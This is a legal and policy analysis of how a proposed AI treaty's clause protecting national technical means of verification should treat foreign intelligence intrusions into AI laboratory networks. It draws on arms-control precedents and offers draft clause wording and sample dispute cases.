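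To deter a rival this way, a state must first learn that the rival is running a threatening project, then find out enough to disable it and to tell it apart from ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore begin their account with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. They believe the spying is easy, and write that for most companies one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough.

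They are also sceptical about keeping a superpower out. They think trying would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies. The attempt would also raise the risk of escalation, since a rival that could no longer see or reach a project might attack before it was too late. They recommend security good enough to stop terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders.

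A supporter of protected intrusion could cite all of this to argue that the eviction makes both the United States and China less safe. If Beijing can no longer see into the laboratory, it may overestimate what is happening there and prepare for sabotage it would otherwise have considered unnecessary.

But the plan does not ask a laboratory to tolerate an intruder. Hendrycks and colleagues list patching known flaws in AI developers' systems as a straightforward task, and want intelligence agencies to warn companies about foreign hackers' methods. They predict that spying will often succeed because defence is hard, but that prediction gives the spy no right to remain. Their ladder of escalation places both the theft of model weights and covert attacks on training runs one rung above espionage. An intruder could use the stolen administrator's account for either.

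They also don't want states to depend on spying alone. They would have states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and other transparency, partly so that nobody disables a data centre that merely serves consumers. One suggestion is an AI system that examines code inside a facility and reports only whether the facility complies.

Some participants in online discussions of AI security have suggested that spies may provide adequate verification without any agreement. Others argue that weak security could reduce the pressure to race. A government that expects to copy its rival's model within weeks has less reason to fear a secret lead, and a developer that expects its model to be stolen has less reason to rush for a lead. Two countries that already assume their supply chains are full of spies might also accept a shared data centre with imperfect secrecy, because they would have little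 left to hide.

The argument about copying is hard to use in defence of the treaty clause, because the lagging government is reassured by its ability to take the model, whereas the clause protects only collection for verification. Theft could also speed up the race. Suppose China steals a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and the United States then secures its laboratories and hurries to regain its lead. Both countries would be closer to a dangerous system, and Washington would have a smaller lead to bargain with. Whether this outweighs the reassurance depends on how long a lead lasts and how quickly a thief can use a stolen model, and nobody has good evidence on either.

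### What lawyers meant by tolerating spies

The idea that spying supports agreements is older than AI. Julius Stone, an Australian scholar of international law, contributed an essay to a 1962 collection on espionage shortly after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2. As Christopher Baker quotes the essay, Stone thought spying could serve a "common-interest function" by warning a state of preparations for a surprise attack. Stone put the legal claim cautiously, writing that "there is no sufficient warrant for saying that international law does not permit" peacetime espionage by states. The absence of a prohibition creates no duty for the state being spied on.

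Even this was controversial. Quincy Wright, an American scholar, argued in the same collection that peacetime espionage violates the target's territorial integrity and political independence. In *The Riddle of the Sands*, Terry (2020) also considers such espionage unlawful in most cases.

Christopher Baker, then a law student in California, developed the argument for tolerating spying in more detail. Governments can prepare for scheduled inspections, and their assurances may be false. India was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test in the late 1990s because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. A government that had only these ways of checking might refuse to sign any agreement. If it can also spy, it may accept an agreement with modest inspections, which is easier to defend at home. It will also trust its partner more once its spies have confirmed what the partner said.

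This explains why states tolerate a practice they condemn in public, but it is less convincing as evidence that espionage makes agreements work. Baker's example of a missed violation is North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme and was found in 2002 to have a second, secret one. Baker argues that effective espionage might have revealed the violation years earlier. But states were free to spy on North Korea throughout that period, and being free to spy did not guarantee that they would detect the violation.

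Baker writes that international law "neither endorses nor prohibits espionage". He notes that most states outlaw spying at home, and he never suggests that they should stop catching spies. He also separates espionage from treaty verification, which is a bigger problem for Beijing. He defines espionage as deceitful collection by people the target has not authorised, and excludes national technical means such as satellites, which treaties expressly permit. In his conclusion, he rejects the idea that espionage is just one of the "arrows" in the verification "quiver".

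Intrusions into computer networks, which Baker did not discuss, resemble both satellite monitoring and espionage. They rely on technology, as satellites do, but a person who logs in with a stolen account uses deceit to enter a system the owner has closed to outsiders. Baker thought satellites were easier to accept partly because they intrude less on territory, and by that measure using a stolen account is closer to espionage.

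Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, offers Beijing more support. Like Lubin, he accepts that a treaty can turn the freedom to spy into a right, and he reads the 1972 promises as creating such a right to gather intelligence on compliance. He describes some arms control treaties as prohibiting counter-intelligence that might interfere with verification. Michigan Law reports a related view from Steven Ratner, a professor there, that international law explicitly allows some kinds of spying, such as checking that states obey treaties.

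Eviction is a form of counter-intelligence, so Chesterman's description would cover it if an intrusion were a protected means of verification. But the arrangements he discusses are satellites, telemetry, the display of missiles and agreed observation flights, and none of them requires a state to keep a foreign agent or device inside its facilities. His article is therefore weak evidence that the 1972 wording protected intrusions.

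Chesterman's account of diplomacy is a better guide to how toleration has usually worked. Governments know that some embassy staff are intelligence officers and generally accept it. Diplomatic law still lets the host expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and Britain expelled 105 Soviet intelligence officers at once in 1971. The other country usually retaliates. In March 2001 the United States told four Russian diplomats to leave within ten days and another 46 to leave by July, and Russia expelled the same numbers on the same timetable. If the same practice applied to networks, Washington could evict the Chinese service, and Beijing could evict any American service it found in return. Both could go on spying, but neither could demand to be let back in.

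### Whether a treaty can rely on stolen access

An intruder can lose access without warning if the laboratory finds the account or replaces its login system for unrelated reasons. The intruder may also lose access by using what it has learned. If Beijing accuses Washington of a violation that only the job logs could reveal, the laboratory will know where to look for the intruder. The spying state therefore has to choose between acting on a violation and keeping the access it needs to detect the next one.

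A government that wanted to cheat could also do the illegal run on an isolated cluster, so that an intruder in the laboratory's main cluster would see only lawful jobs. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, working at the same 40 per cent of peak speed, would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 29 days. The chips would cost some $30 million at the price the MIRI draft assumes. With their cooling, they would draw roughly one and a half megawatts, about as much as a large office building, so satellite images and power data might not reveal them.

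The intruder might still notice indirect signs, such as missing chips, copied training code, or engineers who have stopped logging in. But finding them means searching purchasing records, staff messages and source code, which is a much broader intrusion than reading job logs and also exposes the laboratory's research secrets.

The target can also deceive an intruder it has found. Its staff could leave the account working and make the log show a prohibited training run as a set of small, permitted jobs. Power data might not expose the lie. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could defeat attempts to identify a chip's work from its power consumption. An inspector could ask to re-run a sample of the work on trusted machines, but an intruder cannot. The non-concealment clause might forbid the false log, though a second violation would hardly deter a state that had already broken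 the training limit.

False records could harm an honest state too. If a third country had also entered the cluster and wanted the treaty to fail, it could plant signs of an illegal run for the Chinese service to find. Beijing would then have to judge whether the records were accurate without asking the laboratory to explain them, because it had obtained them in secret.

The access still has value because a cheater has to work around it. Moving to isolated machines costs money and separates researchers from their usual data and tools, and a convincing false log must agree with other records that the intruder might see. Even a small chance of being caught can deter cheating. If a government would gain *G* from an undetected violation and lose *L* if caught, and the probability of being caught is *p*, it gains on average from cheating only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or *p* is below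 *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is four times *G*, a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter the government.

Suppose that satellites, defectors and other sources have a 10 per cent chance of revealing the violation, and that an intruder independently has a 15 per cent chance. Together they have a 23.5 per cent chance, because the chance that both miss it is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. In this example, an intruder who would usually fail still raises the chance of detection enough to deter a violation that would otherwise be profitable. This is the best reply to the complaint that espionage is unreliable, and it explains why a government would be upset to lose a foothold that seldom produced anything.

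The result depends on the stakes. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. If the gain from cheating were four times the loss from being caught, deterrence would need a detection rate of 80 per cent, and a source with a 15 per cent chance of detecting cheating would make little difference.

This calculation also fits evictions poorly, because a laboratory can evict only an intruder it has already found. A cheating government that knows about the stolen account can hide the run from it or feed it false logs, so most of the 15 per cent is lost before anyone cancels the account. The possibility of other, undiscovered intruders still deters cheating. An eviction leaves any others in place, and may even remind the cheater that they could exist. A duty to tolerate known intruders would therefore mainly protect the access that a cheater can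 most easily defeat.

It would also make that access less credible. At present, a service that has been reading logs for months can hope that nobody has noticed. If laboratories had to leave intruders alone, the service could no longer take its continued access as a sign that it was undetected, and would have to consider that the target might have prepared any log to deceive it. However, the security staff who find an intruder may know nothing about a secret government project, so discovery does not always lead to deception.

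Verification loses more when the evicting state is honest. Its logs were accurate and may have persuaded Beijing that the laboratory was staying within the treaty's limits. After the eviction, Beijing loses that reassurance and cannot easily tell whether the laboratory was protecting its weights or preparing to break the treaty. Under mutual deterrence, that doubt could lead to sabotage.

Even this reassurance went to only one side. Spying may reassure the state that does it but unsettles the target, as Engelsberg Ideas, a magazine on history and foreign affairs, points out. This is the dilemma Buchanan described.

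An honest state can usually supply the same facts in other ways, such as inspections or an agreed remote feed of the job logs. Daley describes tamper-evident records of chip use, which a joint technical body would compare with chip inventories. These channels can also be designed to reveal less than a stolen administrator's account, which has no filter. Daley uses "filterability" to mean that the inspected party can confirm that inspectors received the evidence of compliance and not the secrets stored beside it. Daley adds that nobody has yet shown that filtering would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty, so a government that gives up its own source would be relying partly on untested technology.

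States have made this exchange before with simpler means. Chesterman recounts that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs at certain missile bases and display the missiles outside. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view for twelve, presumably so that satellites could photograph it. Each side could therefore learn what was under the other's roofs without placing a spy inside.

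## How to word the clause so that defence stays lawful

Negotiators can settle in the treaty text what the MIRI draft leaves to a judge. They could specify whether "cyber" covers intrusion, what counts as interference, which protective measures are exempt, and what the other side receives when its intruder loses access. The table gives five ways to do this, each with invented sample text.

| Approach | Sample text |
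|---|---|
| Protect intrusion | "National technical means include access to another Party's computer systems without its permission." |
| Exclude unauthorised access | "National technical means do not include unauthorised access to a computer system." |
| Narrow the word "interfere" | "To interfere means to damage, disable or jam another Party's own systems. Denying access is not interference." |
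| Add a security exception | "Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from protecting computer systems, unless it does so to hide a violation." |
| Add the exception and a duty to inform | The same exception, followed by: "A Party that closes a source of information supplies the data listed in the Annex by another route." |

### Where non-interference clauses occur

Although the 1972 wording is famous, drafters have few other models to work from. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) uses a database of arms control agreements kept at Uppsala University in Sweden. It counts ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment among 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All of these provisions were in bilateral treaties, and the paper infers that a multilateral AI treaty protecting national technical means (NTM) “would be novel”.

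Multilateral treaties also contain clauses against interference, including at least two that the count seems to miss. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft, forbids interference and concealment in Article XV. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) forbids interference in Article IV. The database may class these provisions under another heading.

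The test-ban treaty is the most useful precedent for an agreement between the United States and China because both have signed it, though neither has ratified it and it has not entered into force. China had no part in negotiating the conventional forces treaty or the American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties.

### Protecting intrusion outright

An express right to intrude would settle the question of consent, so no judge would have to decide what sovereignty forbids in a computer network. It would also give each government direct evidence of what the other's chips were doing in the years before better monitoring hardware is ready.

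The laboratory would still not know whether the person using the stolen account worked for the treaty partner or for someone else. The partner could solve this by telling the laboratory which account it was using, but if the laboratory then let it stay, the partner would be an authorised observer rather than an intruder. If a laboratory must have an observer, it would do better to issue a read-only account that cannot reach the model weights. A right to intrude is therefore workable only as an agreed monitoring arrangement.

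The right would also benefit the state with the better hackers most. By contrast, the test-ban treaty gives all parties an equal right of verification, "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities". It also requires them to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible". An administrator's account that can start and stop training jobs is hard to reconcile with that standard.

According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. Negotiated inspections can at least limit what inspectors see, whereas a general right to intrude has no such limit. Laboratories also could not honour that right without breaking the domestic laws that require them to secure their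 model weights.

### Leaving unauthorised access out of the definition

Expressly excluding intrusions from the MIRI draft's definition of NTM would be safer than deleting "cyber" from it. Deletion is the simplest change, but it would probably not be enough. The definition uses the word "includes", so its list is not exhaustive, and a complaining government could still argue that an intrusion was a form of "signals" collection.

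Excluding unauthorised access from the clause's protection would make the better reading of the existing draft explicit. It would also make the clause easier to apply, because whether the laboratory had given permission is mostly a matter of fact, while whether a login broke international law depends on the judge's view of sovereignty. Staff would not need to find out who the intruder was or what the intruder wanted before acting.

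Governments that spy might fear that excluding unauthorised access from the definition would read as an admission that spying is wrongful. The United States has said that pure espionage is not wrongful, and would not want a treaty to suggest otherwise. The clause can address this by adding a sentence that the definition does not decide whether unauthorised access is otherwise lawful.

The clause also needs to define "unauthorised". Suppose a laboratory leaves a server open to the internet without a password, and the Chinese service reads job statistics there. Or suppose an employee with a genuine account sells the password. The laboratory wanted neither to happen, but only in the second case did anyone get past a barrier by improper means. Unless the definition covers such cases, the parties would end up disputing the meaning of "unauthorised" instead of "interfere".

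Its more serious weakness is that it covers evictions but not every other defence. Security measures can also close sources that a foreign state was using lawfully. The laboratory might put the open server behind a login, or disguise the traffic patterns that outside observers had used to tell when large jobs were running. Because that collection involved no intrusion, it remains a protected means of verification, and Beijing could call the change deliberate concealment.

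### Defining interference as an attack on the observer's systems

A treaty could keep "cyber" among the protected means and define interference so that closing off access does not count. The superpowers' disputes suggest the same distinction, between attacking a sensor and hiding something from it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* similarly describes New START's promise not to interfere as giving Washington and Moscow confidence that neither was attacking the other's ground and space systems. When the American government explained that promise in 2010, it gave destroying, blinding and jamming as examples of interference.

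Negotiators might find this easier to accept than an exclusion. Intelligence services would keep the word "cyber" and get a practical benefit, because the clause would protect the computers in China from which the service works. Neither government would have to say whether spying is legal.

But the definition covers only the promise not to interfere. If the non-concealment clause stays as it is, Beijing can complain of concealment instead.

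It can also be hard to say which systems belong to the observer. Hackers often work through rented or hijacked machines, so the operation against the laboratory might pass through a server in Virginia that someone rented under a false name. If the clause protected systems based on who owned them, the FBI might interfere with Chinese verification by seizing a machine in its own country. A test based on location avoids this by letting American police seize the server in Virginia while still barring the American government from disabling one in China.

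That would rule out wiping an intruder's server, even if the laboratory saw its weights being copied there and Washington badly wanted to prevent further copies. Stealing weights is not verification, but a server in China that held the weights might also hold job logs that the intelligence service collected to check compliance, and wiping it would destroy both. The restraint is probably still worth accepting, because cutting the connection at the laboratory's end also stops the copying, and attacking a rival's intelligence servers invites an attack in return.

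### Exempting protective measures

Several treaties already contain exceptions for ordinary military practice or for secrecy, though none was written with computer networks in mind.

| Treaty | What the exception covers | Limits the ban on interference? | Limits the ban on concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | No | Yes |
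| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Normal training, maintenance and operations | No | Yes |
| Test-ban treaty (1996) | Sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty | Yes | It has no such ban |
| New START (2010) | Cover at missile bases; weather shelters | No | Yes |

Only the test-ban treaty qualifies the promise not to interfere. Article IV(6) makes that promise "without prejudice to" the right of states "to protect sensitive installations, activities or locations not related to this Treaty". The next paragraph adds a right to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite Article IV as a precedent for their own clause but adopted neither reservation.

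Copying them would not have helped the laboratory much. A submarine base has little to do with nuclear testing, so a state can shield it without hiding anything the test-ban treaty regulates. But an AI treaty regulates the computing cluster that holds the model weights, so an exception for AI has to protect secrets inside the regulated building. It therefore has to depend on why the state took the protective measure, not on whether the building is related to the treaty.

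Article IV(5) of the test-ban treaty also requires NTM to respect "the sovereignty of States". The MIRI draft omits those words. Adding them would strengthen a defending government's argument that an intrusion falls outside the protection, though a judge who accepted the British view of sovereignty would give them little weight.

Article XV of the conventional forces treaty exempts "cover or concealment practices associated with normal personnel training, maintenance or operations". Russia left that treaty in 2023 and NATO's members then suspended it, but the wording is still useful to study. "Normal" has an advantage over SALT II's "current", because what is normal can change over time. Routine patching would easily count as normal, but rebuilding half a data centre after a break-in might not. A state that had always kept its clusters hidden could also say that hiding them was normal.

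New START went furthest. Article X of the treaty forbids "concealment measures that impede verification", without the word "deliberate". It exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases" (bases for long-range land-based missiles) and "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". Negotiators had banned shelters over missile silos in 1979 if they impeded verification, but New START's negotiators allowed shelters three decades later because forbidding them would have disrupted normal operations.

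New START could presumably allow a generous exception to its concealment ban because it also let inspectors into the missile bases. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the Uppsala database to rate the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. New START scored 56.84, second only to the 1991 START treaty at 58.69. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and the number of verification methods and the depth of access weigh most heavily. Even so, New START shows that such an exception is compatible with strong verification, provided that the observer has another way to see what is concealed.

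New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The promise not to interfere with national technical means (NTM) lapsed with the rest of the treaty, as Wilson points out in *A New Era*. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying that the two countries were not holding any dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

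Of the four exceptions, SALT II's is the worst fit for a network. Crews can maintain a missile silo the same way for years, but a laboratory has to change its defences whenever someone finds a new flaw or attackers learn to get round an old measure. A defence that never changes also gives intruders time to study it. An exemption for "current" practices would favour laboratories that were well protected when the treaty took effect and hold the rest at their old level. It would not cover the measures leading American laboratories still need against state services, such as isolated storage for weights and hardware limits on outgoing data, because these would all be new.

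A generous judge might treat patching in general as a current practice, which would cover every later patch. But that reading would not cover a kind of defence the laboratory had never used. The word "current" would also give each side a reason to adopt its concealing practices shortly before signing.

An exception based on purpose avoids these problems, and a drafter can apply it to both bans. Its weakness is that most ways of hiding a training run are also good security. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet keeps out both thieves and foreign observers, and a government can truthfully say it wanted to prevent theft without mentioning the run. If the exception applied whenever security was one of the reasons, a cheating state could always use it. A state should therefore lose the exception if hiding a violation was any part of its purpose.

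The exception should refer to hiding "a violation" rather than "information", because every laboratory hides information from intruders. A state that has kept within the training limits has no violation to hide, so it cannot lose the exception. The drawback is that, to complain successfully about its lost access, the verifying state would have to show that there was probably a violation, and it may have needed the access to find that out.

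### Supplying the information by another route

A duty to supply information is meant to fill that gap. Article IX of New START is a modest example. It provides for the exchange of telemetry from missile tests "on a parity basis". In practice, each side shared data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, so neither government had to rely only on what its antennas could intercept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes going further with "Cooperative Technical Means", which would check nuclear arsenals by remote sensing, without inspectors on site.

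The duty to provide information works better if any party can request a fixed set of facts about a cluster without giving a reason. The sample in the table instead applies the duty when access closes. To claim the information under that wording, Beijing would have to say that it had been inside the laboratory's network and describe what it could no longer see. A laboratory that had only installed a routine patch might not know that it had cut off anyone's access. The rule would also reward breaking in, because a state that lost ten footholds could demand ten replacements.

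An eviction should also remain lawful if the laboratory's government fails to answer the information request on time. That failure should be a separate breach with its own consequences, because the laboratory doesn't control when its government answers. If a late answer made the eviction unlawful, a careful laboratory would have to leave the intruder near the weights until the government had replied.

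No wording can guarantee that the supplied figures are true, because they come from the party under suspicion. That party could falsify them more easily than it could falsify every record an undetected intruder might see, so the figures must be checkable against chip inventories, power use or a rerun of a sample of the work. The figures may also show competitors what a laboratory is planning, by revealing the timing and size of its training runs. Requiring only a short list of facts limits this risk, but it also limits what the verifier learns.

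### A proposed clause

The clause below is this reference's own proposal, and no government has put it forward. It combines the exclusion, the narrow definition of interference, the security exception and the duty to inform. It would amend Article X(1)(b) of the MIRI draft by adding text after the existing items (i) to (iii), which contain the two promises and an encouragement to cooperate against violators outside the treaty. Those items would not change.

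> **(iv) Definition.** For the purposes of Article II(17), National Technical Means do not include unauthorised access to a computer system located in another Party's territory or operated by an entity based there. Access is unauthorised if it bypasses a password or other barrier, or relies on permission obtained by theft, bribery or deception. This item does not decide whether such access is lawful in other respects.
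>
> **(v) Interference.** To interfere with National Technical Means is to damage, disable, blind, jam or take control of equipment or software that another Party uses for verification. It is not interference to deny or end access to a computer system within a Party's own jurisdiction, or to remove equipment or software placed there without permission.
>
> **(vi) Security exception.** Nothing in items (i) and (ii) prevents a Party, or any entity within its jurisdiction, from protecting computer systems, model weights or other confidential information against unauthorised access, theft, alteration or disruption. This applies to both new and existing measures, whoever the intruder is. It does not apply to a measure intended even partly to hide a violation of this Agreement.
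>
> **(vii) Acts that remain forbidden.** Despite item (vi), no Party may do the following, and each Party prevents entities within its jurisdiction from doing so: (a) falsify records that this Agreement requires; (b) destroy those records before the end of the period set in the Annex; (c) except under Article XII, damage, disable or take control of another Party's computer systems outside its own territory.
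>
> **(viii) Information.** A Party may request the information listed in the Annex about any covered chip cluster, without giving reasons. The other Party supplies it within five days. Failure to do so is a separate breach and does not make a protective measure unlawful.
>
> **(ix) Consultation.** A Party that doubts the purpose of a protective measure may raise the matter under Article XI. The measure remains in place meanwhile. The Party that took it explains its purpose, but need not disclose the flaw, its methods of detection or the design of its systems. Raising a concern is not an admission of unauthorised access.

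### How the lines work together

Under item (iv), neither promise protects the Chinese service's access in the opening example, because that access relied on permission obtained by theft. Access to a server that anyone can read without a password remains protected. A laboratory that objects to this can add a password, which item (vi) allows.

The definition also covers data centres that an American laboratory operates abroad. It doesn't stop Beijing from obtaining records from a Chinese cloud company under Chinese law, because the company's system is neither in another party's territory nor run by a foreign company.

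Intrusions are already outside the definition, but item (v) is a backup in case a judge reads the definition narrowly or decides that some login had permission. The item's list of verbs would cover an attack on a satellite as well as one on a collection server. The permission to remove devices applies only to those placed without permission, so it does not cover equipment that inspectors install with the host's agreement.

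Evictions should rarely need item (vi), because items (iv) and (v) already cover them without requiring anyone to establish motives. Item (vi) is mainly for measures that close a lawful source, such as encrypting traffic or taking a cluster offline. The phrase "whoever the intruder may be" means that a laboratory loses nothing by discovering that the intruder works for the treaty partner, so it has no incentive to avoid finding out.

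The exception permits laboratories to protect model weights but does not oblige them to. The MIRI draft has no such duty, and a drafter who wants one should put it in a separate article. If the duty were part of the exception, a complaining government could argue that a laboratory with poor security had both breached the duty and lost the exception.

Item (vii) contains the main safeguards against abuse. It covers only records that the treaty requires, because a ban on all false records would outlaw the decoy systems full of invented files that security staff often set up. A decoy may contain fake model weights or research notes, but not a false version of a job log that the other side might rely on. The item also bans destroying required records, so staff who erase and rebuild a server during a cleanup have to copy the required logs to a safe place first.

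The clause still forbids attacks on another party's computers even if those computers serve no verification purpose, so the parties don't have to argue about what a particular server was for. The reference to Article XII keeps the clause from contradicting the MIRI draft, which allows sabotage as a last resort.

Items (vi) and (vii) both mention entities within a party's jurisdiction, which closes the gap the MIRI draft leaves for private companies. Similarly, Article III of the test-ban treaty requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do.

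The Annex in item (viii) could be short. For each cluster, it might require the number of chips, the start and end of every job, the chips each job used, and the total operations. A rival could then check for unreported computation. A cluster of 2,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty days. If the listed jobs add up to only 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 0.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> are unexplained. That is below the draft's limit for one training run, but two such months together would exceed it. The chips may simply have been idle, and power records would help to test that.

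Requests need a limit too, or a party could use them to harass a competitor. Scher and colleagues allow at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, and a similar limit might work for requests. Their draft also lets the Coalition Technical Body propose changes to the safeguards under Article X, subject to the Executive Council's approval. The list of facts could then be updated as the technology changes without rewriting the clause.

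Consultation would follow the draft's existing timetable, in which a government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The laboratory does not have to let the intruder back in during that time, or explain how it found the intruder, because an explanation would help the foreign service avoid detection next time. The last sentence of item (ix) lets Beijing ask about a change it has noticed without admitting to an operation, although Washington may still infer that there was one.

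### What the verifying state gives up and could ask for

Under this clause, a state could no longer claim that the treaty entitles its intelligence service to stay in a foreign laboratory's network. It would be as free to spy as before, and an evicted service could try to get back in. But it would lose the benefit of an ambiguity in the present MIRI draft. Under that draft, China could at least threaten to call an eviction a breach, and an American government anxious to save the treaty might tell the laboratory to go slowly with the eviction.

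The arrangement would also give a government selected records in place of the raw ones an intruder could read. An intruder might find something nobody thought to list in an annex, such as a message about an undeclared cluster. A government that requests records also reveals which cluster it suspects, which it could avoid by reading the logs secretly. A small team improving training methods would barely show up in job data, so a government worried about banned research would have to rely on other parts of the MIRI draft, including interviews and auditors placed in high-risk organisations.

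In return, the verifying state could first ask for speed. During the five days allowed for an answer, the cluster of 2,000 chips could perform about a third of the operations that the draft permits for a training run. A cluster of 20,000 chips at the same efficiency would reach the limit in about 35 hours, just before the other government had to acknowledge a formal concern. Requests are too slow for clusters of that size, so the verifying state could reasonably demand a continuous feed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favour continuous monitoring as the first layer of an AI treaty, with inspections to investigate anomalies. In their data, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The Coalition Technical Body might therefore be a better operator for the feed than either intelligence service.

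It could also ask for inspections that the suspected state cannot veto, whereas the MIRI draft apparently lets Washington and Beijing do so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to request one when the suspect had a powerful protector. Under such a rule, a large gap between a cluster's capacity and its listed jobs could trigger an inspection without a vote.

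Inspectors could also be stationed permanently outside the building. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar team at a data centre could count the chips going in and out without needing an account on the cluster.

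A smaller concession could be modelled on Article VIII of New START, which required a party that thought its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, for example by giving information in advance. A laboratory cannot announce an eviction beforehand without warning the intruder. But its government could promise to report lasting changes, such as moving a whole cluster offline, soon after they happen.

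The verifying state might also want the clause to outlast the limits on training. The ban on attacking satellites was part of New START, so it ended when the treaty did. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their plan, so negotiators could put the rules on NTM in an agreement that would continue if the training limits lapsed.

How much of this a government could get depends on what it can offer in exchange. Wan and colleagues attribute the strong verification in American-Soviet treaties to both sides having equal reason and ability to demand it. They expect deep access to AI systems to be much harder to agree on than reporting. If Washington and Beijing believed they were about equally good at breaking into each other's laboratories, each would give up roughly the same thing by accepting this clause. A government that thought it was well ahead would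 have less reason to sign, and might prefer to leave the word "cyber" undefined.

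## How to judge a disputed eviction

Even a careful clause will not prevent every dispute, so someone will have to decide whether a particular security measure broke the treaty. The table shows how seven cases would be judged under the MIRI draft as written and with the proposed clause added. In each case, the other government complains that it has lost a source it was using to check compliance.

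| Case | MIRI draft as written | With the proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patch that shuts out an unnoticed intruder | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Eviction of an intruder traced to a treaty party | Probably lawful, but open to dispute | Lawful |
| Company-wide move to post-quantum encryption that also blinds a collector | Probably lawful, unless only effects count | Lawful |
| Isolation of one cluster and deletion of its logs, days before a suspected banned run | Isolation is a breach if the aim was to hide the run; deletion may not be | Deleting required logs is a breach whatever the aim; isolation is a breach if it was meant to hide the run from lawful observation |
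| False records planted for the intruder | Unclear, but a breach if inspectors receive them too | A breach if the treaty requires the record |
| Disabling the intruder's servers abroad | Depends on whether the servers support lawful verification | A breach, except as a Protective Action |
| Arrest of an employee who informed a foreign state | A breach if the employee reported a violation in good faith | The same |

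The patch is lawful under both texts because staff who don't know about an intruder cannot intend to stop one from watching. The eviction is probably lawful under the draft, but only if the judge accepts that "cyber" excludes break-ins or that cancelling an account is not interference. The clause removes that doubt because it does not protect access gained with a stolen account.

The change of encryption gives Beijing a better complaint than the eviction does. Suppose a Chinese service has been recording the laboratory's traffic as it crosses Chinese territory and reading it by exploiting a weakness in the old encryption. That collection involves no break-in, so it is probably a protected means under both texts. But the new encryption doesn't touch the service's equipment, so it is at most concealment, which is prohibited only if it is deliberate. A company that changes every system on a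 published schedule because the old encryption is weak can easily show another purpose. The service can also still record when each message was sent and how large it was, because encryption hides only the contents. The result might be different if the company also began sending dummy traffic to disguise its largest jobs.

### An isolated cluster with missing logs

Suppose the laboratory disconnects a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips from the internet on a Monday and deletes the cluster's job logs. By the end of the week the building is drawing far more power than before. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster would pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 5.8 days.

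The draft's non-concealment clause applies to only part of this apparent cover-up, because it protects only national technical means (NTM). Satellites could never read the job logs, so deleting the logs hurt only the intruder, whose access the draft probably doesn't protect. The disconnection did affect a lawful source, because outside observers can no longer measure the cluster's traffic.

Beijing would do better to rely on other articles. Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. The methods may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network activity, and the operator's own declarations of what the chips are doing. None of these requires an internet connection to the cluster. If the laboratory left the instruments running, Beijing has lost little. If it switched them off, it violated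 Article VII, and nobody has to decide what NTM means. If it never declared the cluster, it violated Article V.

The draft has no rule on how long an operator must keep its job logs. Unless the Coalition Technical Body had set one, deleting the logs might not be a violation. The proposed clause would close that gap, and the judge would not have to work out the staff's motives.

### Telling defence from concealment

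The judge does have to consider motives when assessing the isolation itself, but will rarely have direct evidence of them. Four kinds of circumstantial evidence can help.

| Evidence | Suggests defence | Suggests concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The measure follows an alert, an outside warning or a published fix | It follows a rival's question or precedes heavy chip use, with no known threat |
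| Scope | It covers every machine the intruder could reach | It covers one cluster and ignores other machines the intruder reached |
| Records | Staff copied the logs before cleaning the machines | The logs are gone and nobody has a copy |
| Other verification | Inspectors' cameras and meters kept working | Cameras or meters failed at the same time |

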